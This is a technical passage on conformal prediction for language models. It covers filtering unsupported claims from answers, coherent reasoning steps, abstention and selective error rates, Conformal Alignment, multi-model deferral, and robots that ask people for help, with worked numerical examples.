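The true answer $y^*$ belongs to $E(y)$ exactly when it entails $y$, that is, when everything in $y$ is correct. A guarantee that $E(y)$ contains $y^*$ is therefore also a guarantee that $y$ is correct.

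Suppose a reference work gives Marie Curie's birth as 7 November 1867 in Warsaw, and a model writes that she was born in Warsaw in 1876. The reference doesn't entail this answer, so the set of statements that entail it doesn't contain the truth. Deleting the year leaves "she was born in Warsaw", which the reference entails. Deleting a claim never removes a statement from the set and usually adds many, just as raising the threshold adds diseases to the doctor's list. An answer with no claims corresponds to the list of all nine diseases, because every statement entails it.

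Mohri and Hashimoto call the resulting guarantee conformal factuality, which means that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the reference supports every claim left in the filtered answer. The reference can be a Wikipedia page, a textbook or whatever an annotator can find through Google.

### The filtering procedure

A claim is a single statement, taken from a longer answer, that someone can check by itself. The procedure gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1, which is higher the more likely the claim seems to be right. It has six steps:

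1. Let the model answer each of the $n$ calibration prompts, and split the answers into claims.
2. Compute the confidence of each claim.
3. Label each claim as supported by the reference or not.
4. For each calibration answer, find the lowest cut-off such that, at this cut-off and every higher one, all claims with a confidence above it are supported. This cut-off is the answer's score.
5. Compute the threshold from these scores as in split conformal prediction.
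6. For a new prompt, delete every claim whose confidence is at or below the threshold, and merge the rest into a text.

The score in step 4 is simply the highest confidence of any unsupported claim in the answer, or 0 if there is none. Suppose nine calibration answers have scores of 0, 0, 0.22, 0.35, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.72 and 0.88. At an error level of 0.2, the threshold is the eighth smallest, 0.72. A new answer about Marie Curie contains five claims:

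| Claim | Confidence | Supported? | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was a physicist and chemist | 0.97 | yes | kept |
| She was born in Warsaw | 0.93 | yes | kept |
| She won two Nobel Prizes | 0.85 | yes | kept |
| She was a professor at Oxford | 0.60 | no | deleted |
| She died in 1934 | 0.50 | yes | deleted |

The filter removes the false claim about Oxford, and also the correct year of her death, because its confidence was even lower.

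The proof uses the same rank argument as before. This answer's score is 0.60, the confidence of the Oxford claim. A filtered answer contains an unsupported claim exactly when its score is above the threshold, and the new score is exchangeable with the calibration scores. The filtered answer is therefore fully supported with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and this probability is at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$ if there are no ties. Ties are common in practice because every answer without an error scores 0. If a model gets 78% of its answers entirely right and the target is 70%, the threshold will usually be 0, in which case the filter removes nothing.

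An annotator has to label each claim only once, instead of labeling every shortened version of every answer. This shortcut assumes that merging the claims into a text neither adds nor removes claims.

The guarantee holds for any measure of confidence, but a poor measure deletes many correct claims before it reaches the wrong ones. Of the measures Mohri and Hashimoto tried, the best came from asking the model the same question five more times and counting how many of the new answers supported the claim. The idea is that correct claims tend to recur across sampled answers, while invented details vary.

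### Results with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto ran the original experiments around the turn of 2024 with GPT-4. The model wrote the answers, split them into claims, compared them and merged the remaining claims. Mohri and Hashimoto used 50 prompts from each of three datasets and labelled the claims by hand because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels.

| Dataset | Fully correct answers before | After filtering | Claims kept |
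|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (short biographies) | 30% | 80% | about half |
| NaturalQuestions (Google queries) | 78% | 93% | about three quarters |
| MATH (competition problems) | 75% | 95% | about 90%, but at a gain of 15 points, not 20 |

The filter usually removed only part of a biography. It deleted a Canadian journalist's date of birth and award nominations but kept his career at the *Globe and Mail*. However, it reduced a Colombian high jumper's biography to a statement of uncertainty and advice to use a search engine.

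Over 1,000 random splits into 25 calibration prompts and 25 test prompts, the measured share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of this is noise from the small test sets, and the rest is the variation between calibration sets described earlier.

Mohri and Hashimoto also prove a guarantee for weaker targets, such as at least 70% of the remaining claims being correct instead of all of them. Relaxing the target kept few additional claims in the answers.

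### Different topics and prompts

A single threshold for all prompts can be too lax for one topic and too strict for another. In 2024, John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès addressed this by applying their conditional method, described in the section on subgroups, to claim filtering. The guarantee then holds within each topic the user specifies. They also trained the confidence measure so that filtering keeps more correct claims.

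Their other change was to let the level of the guarantee vary with the prompt. If meeting a 90% guarantee would require deleting nearly all of an answer, the user may prefer to keep most of it with a 70% guarantee. The user then has to check the level for each answer. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) describes these guarantees as weaker but adaptive.

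In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) adapt the threshold to each prompt without knowing its topic. A small neural network predicts the threshold from a numerical summary of the prompt. Separate calibration data then determine one multiplier for all the predicted thresholds. As with the scaled residual, poor predictions don't affect average coverage, but they make coverage less even across prompts.

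They tested this on eight topics, with 300 answers each and a target of 80%. These are the results for Gemma-3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters:

| Method | Needs the topic | Fully correct answers, lowest to highest topic | Average distance from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | no | 65% to 88% | 6.5 points |
| Predicted cut-offs | no | 78% to 81% | 0.9 points |
| One threshold per topic | yes | 79% to 81% | 0.5 points |
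| Method of Cherian, Gibbs and Candès | yes | 81% to 83% | 2.1 points |

With one threshold, answers about artworks were the worst and those about films the best. The 2024 method was above target for every topic, but it deleted more claims to get there. The predicted thresholds came close to separate thresholds, but they have no guarantee for any topic, and their results varied more between random splits than the single threshold's did.

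All four methods removed about 80% of the claims or more. With Gemma-3, an average of 4.6 claims per answer remained under the single threshold and 4.8 under the predicted cut-offs, and both deleted about 81% of the correct claims. These figures imply that the original answers had roughly 25 claims each. One confident error determines the score of such an answer, however many of its other claims are correct, so guarantees for long answers require removing many correct claims.

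### Reasoning steps that depend on one another

The procedure evaluates each claim separately, but claims often refer to other claims. In one biography, GPT-4 wrote that an Indian high jumper had polio as a child and took up sport despite this. The filter deleted the claim about polio but kept the claim that he pursued sport "despite his condition".

Removing claims from a mathematical solution can make it unreadable. Rubin-Toles and colleagues give an example in which the filter deleted one of two formulas for the slope of a line but kept the next step, which begins "Setting these equal". They therefore require coherent factuality, which means that each claim must be deducible from the claims before it, the prompt and accepted background knowledge. What counts as background depends on the problem. A solution may normally use the fact that $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational, but not if the problem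 is to prove that fact.

Their method uses another model, GPT-4o, to draw a graph of which claims depend on which. At each cut-off, it deletes the claims that fail, then any claim that depends on a deleted one. Calibration uses these pruned solutions. Pruning only after an ordinary calibration would also give coherent solutions, but it tends to delete more claims than the target requires.

On MATH problems, the method kept close to 80% of the claims at 90% coherent factuality, and nearly 90% at 85%. At an error level of 0.1, though, only 64% of the error-free solutions contained the correct final answer, and the rest were incomplete.

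A user can give such a partial solution back to the model and ask it to fill the gaps. At an error level of 0.1, this reduced the error rate from 28% to 11%, compared with 17% when the partial solution came from the original filter. The completed solution contains new claims, so the guarantee no longer applies.

GPT-4o had trouble drawing graphs for long solutions. A bad graph doesn't invalidate the guarantee if annotators label the pruned solutions directly. But if they save time by labelling single claims and relying on the graph for the rest, mistakes in the graph cause mistakes in the labels.

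#### Training the measure of confidence

Scoring steps by how often they recur when the model is asked again penalises steps that are correct but unusual. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) describes an error-free 12-step solution that relied on Vieta's formulas, which the model rarely used in its repeated answers. At an error level of 0.06, the filter deleted all 12 steps.

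They instead combine 30 features of each claim, including its repetition count, its place in the solution and its connections in the graph. To learn the weights, they replace every yes-or-no decision in the coherent method with a smooth approximation, as in conformal training for classifiers. With the learned measure and exact cut-offs, the original method kept nine of the 12 steps.

On 202 MATH problems, the trained measure met its coverage target at error levels from 0.05 to 0.08 and kept 60% to 105% more claims than repetition counts did. The largest gain, 141%, was at an error level of 0.03, where the average rose from only 0.73 claims per solution to 1.76, out of about 7.3, and coverage was up to half a percentage point short of the target. At 0.01 and 0.02, the method deleted every claim. On FELM, a dataset with simpler reasoning, it met the target at nine of ten error levels and kept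 more claims than repetition counts did at six of those nine.

Some of the most influential features describe the form of a solution but little of its content. In the Vieta example, the two largest contributions for one step came from its position and its connections. Hittesdorf and colleagues warn that the measure may do worse on reasoning that is well structured but wrong.

#### Stopping during generation

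Deleting steps afterwards wastes the work that the model did after its first mistake. In *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compute a score for the partial solution after each new step and stop generating as soon as the score exceeds the calibrated threshold. They keep the solution up to the last step at which the score was within the threshold. They report that models reason more accurately from these partial solutions than from pruned ones, with an average improvement of 18.77%.

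Their proof requires a score that never falls as the solution grows, but a learned estimate of risk can fall, so they add a penalty $\lambda$ for every claim. Nobody can compute how large $\lambda$ must be for all possible prompts, so they choose it based on how much the estimate fluctuates on the calibration data. A simpler remedy would be to use the highest score so far, both in calibration and afterwards. This can't fall, and for any given threshold it stops the model at the same step as the original score would.

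Wang and colleagues also consider the opposite guarantee, that the output contains every correct claim with probability at least $1-\alpha$, even if some false ones remain. They do so because the coherent method kept an average of only 17% of the claims on one question-answering dataset, and none for many questions. Researchers who will check every step may prefer this guarantee, but patients should not rely on it if they won't check the answer themselves.

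### Empty answers and distractors

An answer with no claims contains no false claims, so it counts as correct. A system that always returned an empty text would have 100% factuality. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, examine how much this matters for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. In their tests the document always contained what the model needed to answer, so an empty answer was a failure. They propose four measures:

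- The non-empty rate is the share of answers with at least one claim left.
- Non-vacuous factuality is the share of these non-empty answers in which every claim is supported.
- Sufficient correctness is the share of all filtered answers with enough correct information to answer the question.
- Conditional sufficient correctness is the same share, but only among questions that the unfiltered answer had already answered.

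For example, suppose that of 100 filtered answers, 40 are empty, 50 are fully supported and 10 contain an error. Factuality is 90%, which meets the target, but the non-empty rate is 60%, and non-vacuous factuality is 50 out of 60, or 83%. If 80 of the original answers were sufficient and 30 still are, the filter has made 50 of them insufficient. The guarantee doesn't limit how low the non-empty rate or non-vacuous factuality can fall, or how many answers the filter can make insufficient. The next section describes methods that control the error rate among the questions a system answers rather than declines.

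Chen and colleagues found that at high targets the filter often left little useful content. Larger models did not reliably give better confidence values. On biographies, a specialised model with 184 million parameters, trained to judge whether a text supports a statement, did at least as well as the language models. A call to this model takes about a thirtieth of the computation of a call to gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model.

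They also deliberately broke exchangeability by calibrating the filter on Mohri and Hashimoto's 50 labelled GPT-4 answers per dataset and applying it to answers from smaller models. Factuality often fell below the target, particularly at high targets and on mathematics. A company that replaces its language model should therefore recalibrate the filter, even if its users keep asking the same questions.

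A harsher test replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the correct claims in the test answers with distractors, which are plausible but false claims. A language model wrote each distractor and then had to confirm that it could have made that mistake. Factuality dropped sharply as the share of distractors rose. If the confidence values don't distinguish distractors from correct claims, and a quarter of the claims are distractors, an answer with four claims left after filtering has a $0.75^4$, or 32%, chance of containing no distractors.

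Factuality returned to the target when the calibration answers included the same share of distractors as the test answers, because the two sets were exchangeable again. But this raised the threshold so far that filtering left many more answers empty. With too few distractors in calibration, factuality stayed below the target, and users who expect misleading material rarely know how much to expect.

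### Errors in the labels

In most of the recent experiments, a language model labels the claims. If it rejects a correct claim, the threshold can only rise, so the filter becomes stricter than necessary. If it accepts a false one, the threshold may be too low.

Suppose filtered answers contain four claims on average, and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of these claims. Up to 8% of the answers then contain such a claim, so with a 90% guarantee, only 82% of answers may be correct. To restore the 90% guarantee, the user would have to calibrate at an error level of 0.02 instead of 0.1, which requires at least 49 calibration prompts and deletes many more claims. The user would also have to know the 2% rate, which only careful human labelling can provide.

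The published checks of model judges against human labels are small. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones for 40 claims and found an F1 score of 0.898 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). Most disagreements were correct claims that GPT-4o rejected, which is the safer kind of mistake. Chen and colleagues had two graduate students label 200 claims. The labels from their judge, gpt-5-nano, matched one student's on 76.5% of the claims and the other's on 77.0%, while the two students' labels matched on 73.0%.

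Chen and colleagues conclude that the judge is about as good as a single human annotator. That seems fair, but it is worrying for the guarantee. The students disagreed about 54 of the 200 claims, so for more than a quarter of the claims, either one student was wrong or the question had no clear answer. A guarantee that 95% of answers contain only supported claims is hard to interpret if people can't agree on which claims are supported.

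Even perfect labels would show only whether the reference supports each claim. If the reference is out of date, the filter can keep a false claim, and if the reference omits a fact, a true claim counts as unsupported. Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective statements as supported, so praise for an athlete's determination does not lower the measured factuality. The labels also don't measure relevance. Rubin-Toles and colleagues acknowledge that a logically sound digression would pass their test, although they found that the models' answers were generally relevant to the question.

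Deleting a claim can also change how a reader understands the others. Suppose a patient asks about a painkiller, and the model answers that the drug works well for back pain but that people with kidney disease should avoid it. Both claims are correct, but the model repeats the warning less often when asked again, so the filter deletes it. The remaining claim is supported by the reference, but a patient with kidney disease who reads it may take the drug.

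## Answering or abstaining: selective generation with a certified error rate

Claim filtering removes part of an answer. A system can also withhold the whole answer, for example by replying "I don't know", or offer several answers and let the user choose. Guarantees for such systems come in three forms that are easy to confuse:

- At least 90% of the sets of sampled answers contain a correct one.
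- The system answers wrongly on at most 10% of all prompts.
- At most 10% of the answers that the system gives are wrong.

Suppose a system produces a main answer and ten further samples for each prompt. It gives the main answer if at least six of the samples agree with it, and otherwise abstains. On 100 prompts, it might do this:

| | Some sampled answer is correct | No sampled answer is correct |
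|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 36 | 0 |
| Answers wrongly | 5 | 4 |
| Abstains | 41 | 14 |

If the main answer counts as a sample, 82% of the sets contain a correct answer. The system gives a wrong answer on 9% of all prompts. But it gives only 45 answers, nine of them wrong, so its selective error rate, the error rate among the prompts it answers, is 20%. The system meets only one of the three guarantees, the limit on wrong answers among all prompts.

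A 10% limit on the selective error rate would also limit wrong answers to 10% of all prompts. The reverse doesn't hold, because the selective error rate is the overall error rate divided by the share of prompts answered, here 9% divided by 45%, or 20%.

### Sets that contain a correct answer

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build a set one sample at a time:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
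2. Reject it if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. Otherwise add it.
3. Stop if confidence in the set is high enough, or after a maximum number of samples. Otherwise return to step 1.

Quality can be the probability that the model assigns to the text, adjusted for length, and confidence in the set can be the quality of its best answer. This leaves three thresholds to choose, for quality, similarity and stopping. Quach and colleagues choose them with learn-then-test, using a loss of 1 if the set contains no acceptable answer and 0 otherwise. If a setting misses on $w$ of $n$ calibration prompts, its p-value is

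$$\mathbb{P}\{\text{Binomial}(n, \alpha) \le w\}.$$

With 100 prompts, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a single setting passes if it misses at most 13 times. Among the settings that pass, the method picks one that gives small answer sets and takes few samples after the first acceptable answer. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over calibration sets, at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of future answer sets contain an acceptable answer. The prompts must be drawn independently, so they can't be successive turns of one conversation.

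"Conformal Language Modeling" tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions from TriviaQA, drawing at most 20 samples per input. The average miss rate never exceeded the target. On TriviaQA with the 2023 model LLaMA-13B, using the answers' probabilities to decide when to stop sampling gave sets less than half the size of those from a fixed number of samples, averaged over the error levels tested.

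#### When no sample is correct

If every sample were correct with probability 0.475, independently of the others, four samples would include a correct one 92% of the time. But real prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose samples are correct with probability 0.9 for half the prompts and 0.05 for the other half. The average is still 0.475, but all four samples are wrong on 41% of prompts, and with 20 samples, all are wrong on 18%.

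If the model samples no correct answer for 18% of prompts, no rule for choosing among the samples can have a miss rate below 18%. In ordinary conformal prediction, an infinite threshold keeps every possible answer, including the right one, but here it keeps only the sampled answers. If the user asks for an error level of 0.1, learn-then-test will usually find no setting that passes and will return none. The user can allow more samples, improve the model or accept a higher error level. Leaving the prompts with no correct sample out of the calibration set would hide the problem, because a threshold with 90% coverage on the other 82% of prompts has only about 74% coverage overall.

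#### Thresholds that depend on the prompt

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) uses a fixed number of sampled answers per prompt and a verifier, a program that gives better answers lower scores. Each calibration prompt's score is the lowest score among its correct samples. The set of samples scoring at or below a threshold contains a correct answer exactly when the prompt's score is at or below that threshold. The threshold varies with features of the prompt, such as how much the sampled answers disagree, using the conditional method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès.

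These are their results on TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B and a target of 70%:

| Method | Sets with a correct answer | Same, in the worse of two groups | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer only | 73.4% | 55.9% | 1.00 |
| One threshold | 69.5% | 49.3% | 0.90 |
| Prompt-dependent thresholds, slightly stricter target | 70.0% | 69.2% | 0.99 |
| Prompt-dependent thresholds, shortened sets | 68.4% | 62.8% | 0.88 |

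Prompt-dependent thresholds raised coverage in the worse group by up to 20 percentage points. The version with shortened sets drops every answer sampled after the best accepted one, which can remove the only correct answer. Its coverage was 76.2% against a target of 80%.

On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the gain was less clear. With a 95% coverage target, the shortened sets averaged 2.35 answers, compared with 4.73 with a single threshold, and coverage in the worst of five groups rose from 80% to 88%. But the top answer alone was correct 96.4% of the time, and 86.5% in the worst group, so there was little reason to offer a set.

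If prediction sets contain fewer than one answer on average, some of them are empty. Ye and colleagues treat an empty set as an abstention, but it still counts as a miss in the coverage guarantee, whereas in conformal abstention it does not count as an error.

### Wrong answers among all prompts

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, measure confidence by agreement between samples. In their experiments, the model gives its main answer with randomness switched off, and the confidence is how many of ten further samples match that answer. The system answers if at least $\lambda$ of them match.

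The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or an abstention. Raising $\lambda$ can turn a wrong answer into an abstention but never the reverse, so the loss falls steadily and conformal risk control applies. Here is the opening example at several thresholds, with its 100 prompts now serving as the calibration set:

| Matches required ($\lambda$) | Answers given | Wrong answers | Wrong, of all prompts | Wrong, of answers given |
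|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 70 | 20 | 20% | 29% |
| 6 | 45 | 9 | 9% | 20% |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2% | 8% |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 2% | 20% |

At an error level of 0.1, the number of wrong answers plus one can be at most 10.1, so of these thresholds the method picks 6. The expected share of future prompts with a wrong answer is then at most 10%.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested this with Gemini Pro, a 2023 Google model, on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when somebody could have visited a place. The table below shows the results with 3,200 calibration prompts and a target of 10%. The last column is the overall error rate divided by the share answered.

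| Measure of confidence | Wrong, of all prompts | Abstentions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching samples, compared one at a time | 6.5% | 11.2% | 7.3% |
| Matching samples, estimated in one query | 8.2% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| Probability of the answer's text | 8.4% | 21.9% | 10.8% |

An answer's probability is a poor signal when the answer is long, because it depends heavily on length. Using it led to about twice as many abstentions, and more than 10% of the answers given were wrong, although the guarantee held. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, it worked about as well as counting matches.

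A small calibration set makes the system abstain more. With 15 prompts, a threshold passes only if it allows no wrong answers, and the system abstained about half the time when it estimated matches in one query. With 100 prompts, it abstained 15% of the time.

#### Deciding whether two answers match

The method compares samples with one another to estimate confidence, and compares the main answer with the reference to produce the calibration labels. Mistakes in the first comparison only make the system less useful, but mistakes in the second can invalidate the guarantee.

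Whether two answers match depends on the question. "London" and "Paris" match if the question asks for any European capital. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore show the language model the question with both answers and ask it to rate their similarity from 0 to 10. On 100 hand-checked Temporal Sequences answers, using the model's ratings with a cut-off of 7 led to four mistakes, compared with 45 for a standard measure of word overlap.

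Conformal risk control also sets the matching cut-off, to limit how often a wrong answer passes as a match. Four mistakes in 100 give a limit of 5/101, or about 5%. The true error rate can therefore be up to five percentage points above the measured one, so a measured rate of 8.2% could mean a true rate of 13.2%, above the 10% target. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) describes how to set the matching cut-off and the abstention threshold together on one calibration set.

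### Wrong answers among those given

Most users never see the prompts on which a system abstains for somebody else, so the selective error rate is closer to what they care about. The requirement is

$$\mathbb{P}\{\text{wrong} \mid \text{answered}\} \le \alpha.$$

Multiplying by the probability of answering turns this into a limit of $\alpha$ on the expected value of the loss

$$\ell = \mathbf{1}\{\text{answered and wrong}\} - \alpha\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{answered}\} + \alpha.$$

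The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct one and $\alpha$ for an abstention. A stricter threshold lowers the loss when it withholds a wrong answer, but raises it from 0 to $\alpha$ when it withholds a correct one. In the example with $\alpha = 0.1$, the average loss is 0.145 at $\lambda = 6$, 0.095 at $\lambda = 8$ and 0.11 at $\lambda = 10$. It rises between $\lambda = 8$ and $\lambda = 10$ because the two remaining wrong answers have full agreement, so the stricter threshold withholds only correct ones. Conformal risk control doesn't apply to a loss that can rise as the threshold gets stricter.

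#### Binomial tests

Learn-then-test does apply. If the prompts are independent and the threshold is fixed, the number of wrong answers among the $m$ answers given is binomial, so a threshold with $w$ wrong answers has the p-value $\mathbb{P}\{\text{Binomial}(m, \alpha) \le w\}$.

In the example, two wrong answers in 25 give a p-value of 0.54, so the observed 8% is no evidence that the true rate is below 10%. With 1,000 calibration prompts in the same proportions, 20 of 250 answers would be wrong. This still fails at $\delta = 0.1$, since passing requires at most 18 wrong answers. With 2,000 prompts, 40 wrong answers in 500 would pass. Even a system that makes no mistakes needs at least 22 answers to pass at $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$. A sequence of tests should therefore begin at a threshold that leaves enough answers, rather than at the strictest one.

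#### The stability bound

The average guarantee from Angelopoulos's stability theorem can require less data. The rule picks the lowest threshold whose average calibration loss is at most $\alpha$. Let $K$ be the largest number of places by which removing one example moves this threshold in the ranking of prompts by confidence. The theorem's allowance for instability, $\beta$, is then

$$\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1} \cdot \max(\alpha, 1-\alpha).$$

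For $n = 1{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and an average $K$ of 3, $\beta$ is 0.0054. $K$ is small when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well, but it can be large when the error rate stays close to $\alpha$ over a long stretch of the ranking.

The resulting limit on the selective error rate should be $\alpha + \beta/\mathbb{P}\{\text{answered}\}$, not $\alpha + \beta$ as Angelopoulos states, because $\beta$ bounds the excess in the average loss, and converting this to a selective error rate means dividing by the share answered. If the system answers half of all prompts, the excess in the example is 1.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. In his ImageNet experiment with a 90% accuracy target, the uncorrected rule's accuracy was slightly below 90%, and subtracting an estimate of $\beta$ from $\alpha$ brought it slightly above. Learn-then-test gave fewer predictions, and its results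 varied more.

#### Selective generation by entailment

Minjae Lee and colleagues, in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (2024), certify the selective error rate for free text. They count an answer as correct if an entailment relation holds between it and the reference, so the wording can differ. One version of their method requires human labels for every calibration answer. Another uses a small labelled set to calibrate an automatic entailment checker, which then labels many more answers. The certificate includes a bound on the checker's mistakes.

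#### Conformal Alignment

Yu Gui, Ying Jin and Zhimei Ren proposed Conformal Alignment in 2024 for choosing trustworthy outputs from a batch. "Alignment" here means that an output meets a chosen standard, such as agreement with an expert's X-ray report. The method has three steps:

1. Train a predictor on some of the labelled outputs to estimate whether an output meets the standard.
2. For each new output, compute the p-value $(1 + b)/(n+1)$, where $b$ is the number of bad calibration outputs that the predictor rates at least as highly.
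3. Sort the p-values of the $m$ new outputs and find the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th smallest is at most $\alpha r/m$. Keep the $r$ outputs with the smallest p-values.

Step 3 is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, here the expected share of bad outputs among those selected. The share counts as zero if the method selects none.

Suppose there are 99 calibration outputs and 20 new ones, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the six smallest p-values are 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The sixth is at most $0.1 \times 6/20 = 0.03$. If no larger $r$ passes, the method selects six outputs. A p-value of 0.03 means that about 3% of all outputs are both bad and rated this highly. Among 20 new outputs, that is 0.6 such outputs on average, or 10% of the six selected.

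The p-values rely on the usual rank argument. The method gives every good output the lowest possible score and every bad one its predicted rating. The probability that a new output is both bad and among the top 3% of scores is then at most 3%. With a poor predictor, the guarantee still holds, but the method selects fewer outputs. The same procedure would suit the drug company from the earlier example, which wants to pursue only promising compounds.

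The meaning of the guarantee depends on the batch size $m$. If prompts arrive one at a time, $m$ is 1 and the share of bad outputs among those selected is either 0 or 1, so its expected value is the probability that the system selects an output and the output is bad. Conformal Alignment then controls only the rate of wrong answers among all prompts, as conformal abstention does. It comes close to controlling the selective error rate when it selects many outputs from a large batch.

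### Deliberation among several models

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, let Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B discuss multiple-choice questions for up to four rounds. After each round, the system averages the models' probabilities and records the leading answer's probability and its margin over the second. It finds between 128 and 512 calibration questions with similar values and computes the share on which the leading answer was right. It then subtracts one allowance for sampling error and another for differences between those questions and the new one. If the result is high enough, the system acts on the answer. If it is still too low after the fourth round, the system passes the question to a person.

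The user sets a limit $\beta$ on the probability of a wrong action, which covers three sources of error: $\delta$ for a failure of the calibration, $\varepsilon$ for information lost by reducing the discussion to two numbers, and the remainder $\alpha$ for the acceptable chance that an answer above the threshold is wrong. The selective error rate is then at most

$$\alpha + \varepsilon + \frac{\delta}{\mathbb{P}\{\text{acted}\}}.$$

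This guarantee isn't distribution-free, because it requires $\varepsilon$ and the allowance for differences between neighbours to both be large enough. The data can provide evidence against that assumption but can't prove it.

The table gives the measured results. The last column applies the formula to the budgets in the experiments, with $\delta = 0.03$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$.

| Benchmark | Error after the last round, without deferring | Share acted on | Selective error rate | Certified limit on it |
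|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 76% | 3% | 23% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 84% | 4% | 34% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 71% | 6% | 39% |
| LogiQA | 24% | 28% | 11% | 39% |
| GPQA | 28% | 53% | 18% | 80% |
| MuSR | 34% | 9% | 30% | none |

Deferring reduced the error rate on every benchmark, but the certificates are very loose. Wang and colleagues emphasise that the method used only 9 to 12% of its error budget on the four larger benchmarks. However, the budgets were higher than the models' error rates without any deferral (on BIG-Bench Hard, the budget was 33% and the error rate was 8%), so a system that always acted after the last round would also have stayed within them.

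On the four larger benchmarks, a plain confidence threshold tuned to act on the same share of questions came within half a percentage point of the method's accuracy. Wang and colleagues accept this and see the method's benefit as setting the threshold from a declared budget before deployment.

### Confident mistakes and the cost of labels

A threshold can remove a wrong answer only if the system's confidence in it is low. A misconception that the model repeats in every sample looks the same as knowledge, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge. In the example with 100 prompts, the lowest selective error rate at any listed threshold is 8%. If that is also the true minimum, no amount of calibration data will certify a 5% rate, and the system would have to abstain on every prompt. A limit on the share of all prompts that get wrong answers is easier to meet, since enough abstentions can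 bring that share down to zero. Lowering the selective error rate further requires a better model or a better confidence signal, such as a separate verifier. Agreement among several models also helps, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

Certifying a very low error rate also takes many labels. A binomial test needs at least 299 answers without a mistake to certify a selective error rate of 1% with 95% confidence. A system that answers a quarter of its prompts needs about 1,200 calibration prompts to produce that many answers. But people need to check only the answers the system would give at the loosest threshold tested, because an abstention has the same loss whether or not the withheld answer was right.

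An automatic grader costs less. Quach and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds if the grader rejects some good answers, as long as it never accepts a bad one. Exact matching comes close to meeting this condition for trivia questions, but it makes the sets larger. The condition is harder to meet for long texts. Their grader for X-ray reports checks whether 14 automatically extracted labels match those from the radiologist's report, so it can accept a report that is wrong about something the labels don't cover.

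## Robots that ask for help and agents held to a risk level

A robot can abstain too, by asking a person what to do next. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use prediction sets to decide when it should ask. Their method, KnowNo, is for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. It has four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
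2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probability for each letter is its confidence in that option.
3. The prediction set keeps every option whose score, one minus the probability, is at or below the calibrated threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the set to a person, who picks the right option or stops the robot.

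The multiple-choice format avoids scoring whole sentences, whose probabilities depend heavily on their length.

Suppose someone tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The model gives a probability of 0.55 to heating the plastic bowl, 0.30 to heating the metal one, and 0.15 to the other three options together. If the threshold is 0.78, the prediction set keeps options with a probability of at least 0.22. Both bowls qualify, so the robot asks which one to use. If the instruction had mentioned the plastic bowl and the model had given that option 0.93, the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

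Coverage implies task success only if the scene description is accurate, the robot can carry out the right step, and the person always picks that step when the set contains it (and supplies it when the right option is E). Under these assumptions, the robot fails only when the set omits the right step. If the set then has several options, the person stops the robot and the task stays undone. If it has only one, the robot takes the wrong step without asking. Both count as failures, so a robot with an 85% success rate could still heat the wrong bowl 15% of the time.

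Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios and wanted the target success rate to hold with 99% probability over the draw of the calibration set. A target of 85% then requires setting the error level to about 0.11 instead of 0.15.

### Calibrating whole tasks

Calibrating each step separately gives no useful guarantee for a long task. If a task has ten steps, each with 90% coverage, and misses are independent, all ten sets contain the right step only 35% of the time. In the worst case, each step's misses fall on a different tenth of the tasks, so every task has a miss. An error level of 0.01 per step would give 90% coverage for the whole task, but it requires at least 99 calibration examples for each step and makes the sets larger.

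KnowNo instead treats a whole task as one calibration example and scores it by its worst step. If the model gave the right steps probabilities of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.80, the task's score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. KnowNo sets the threshold from these task scores and applies it at every step. In a new task, every set contains the right step exactly when the worst step's score is at or below the threshold, so the usual rank argument covers the whole task.

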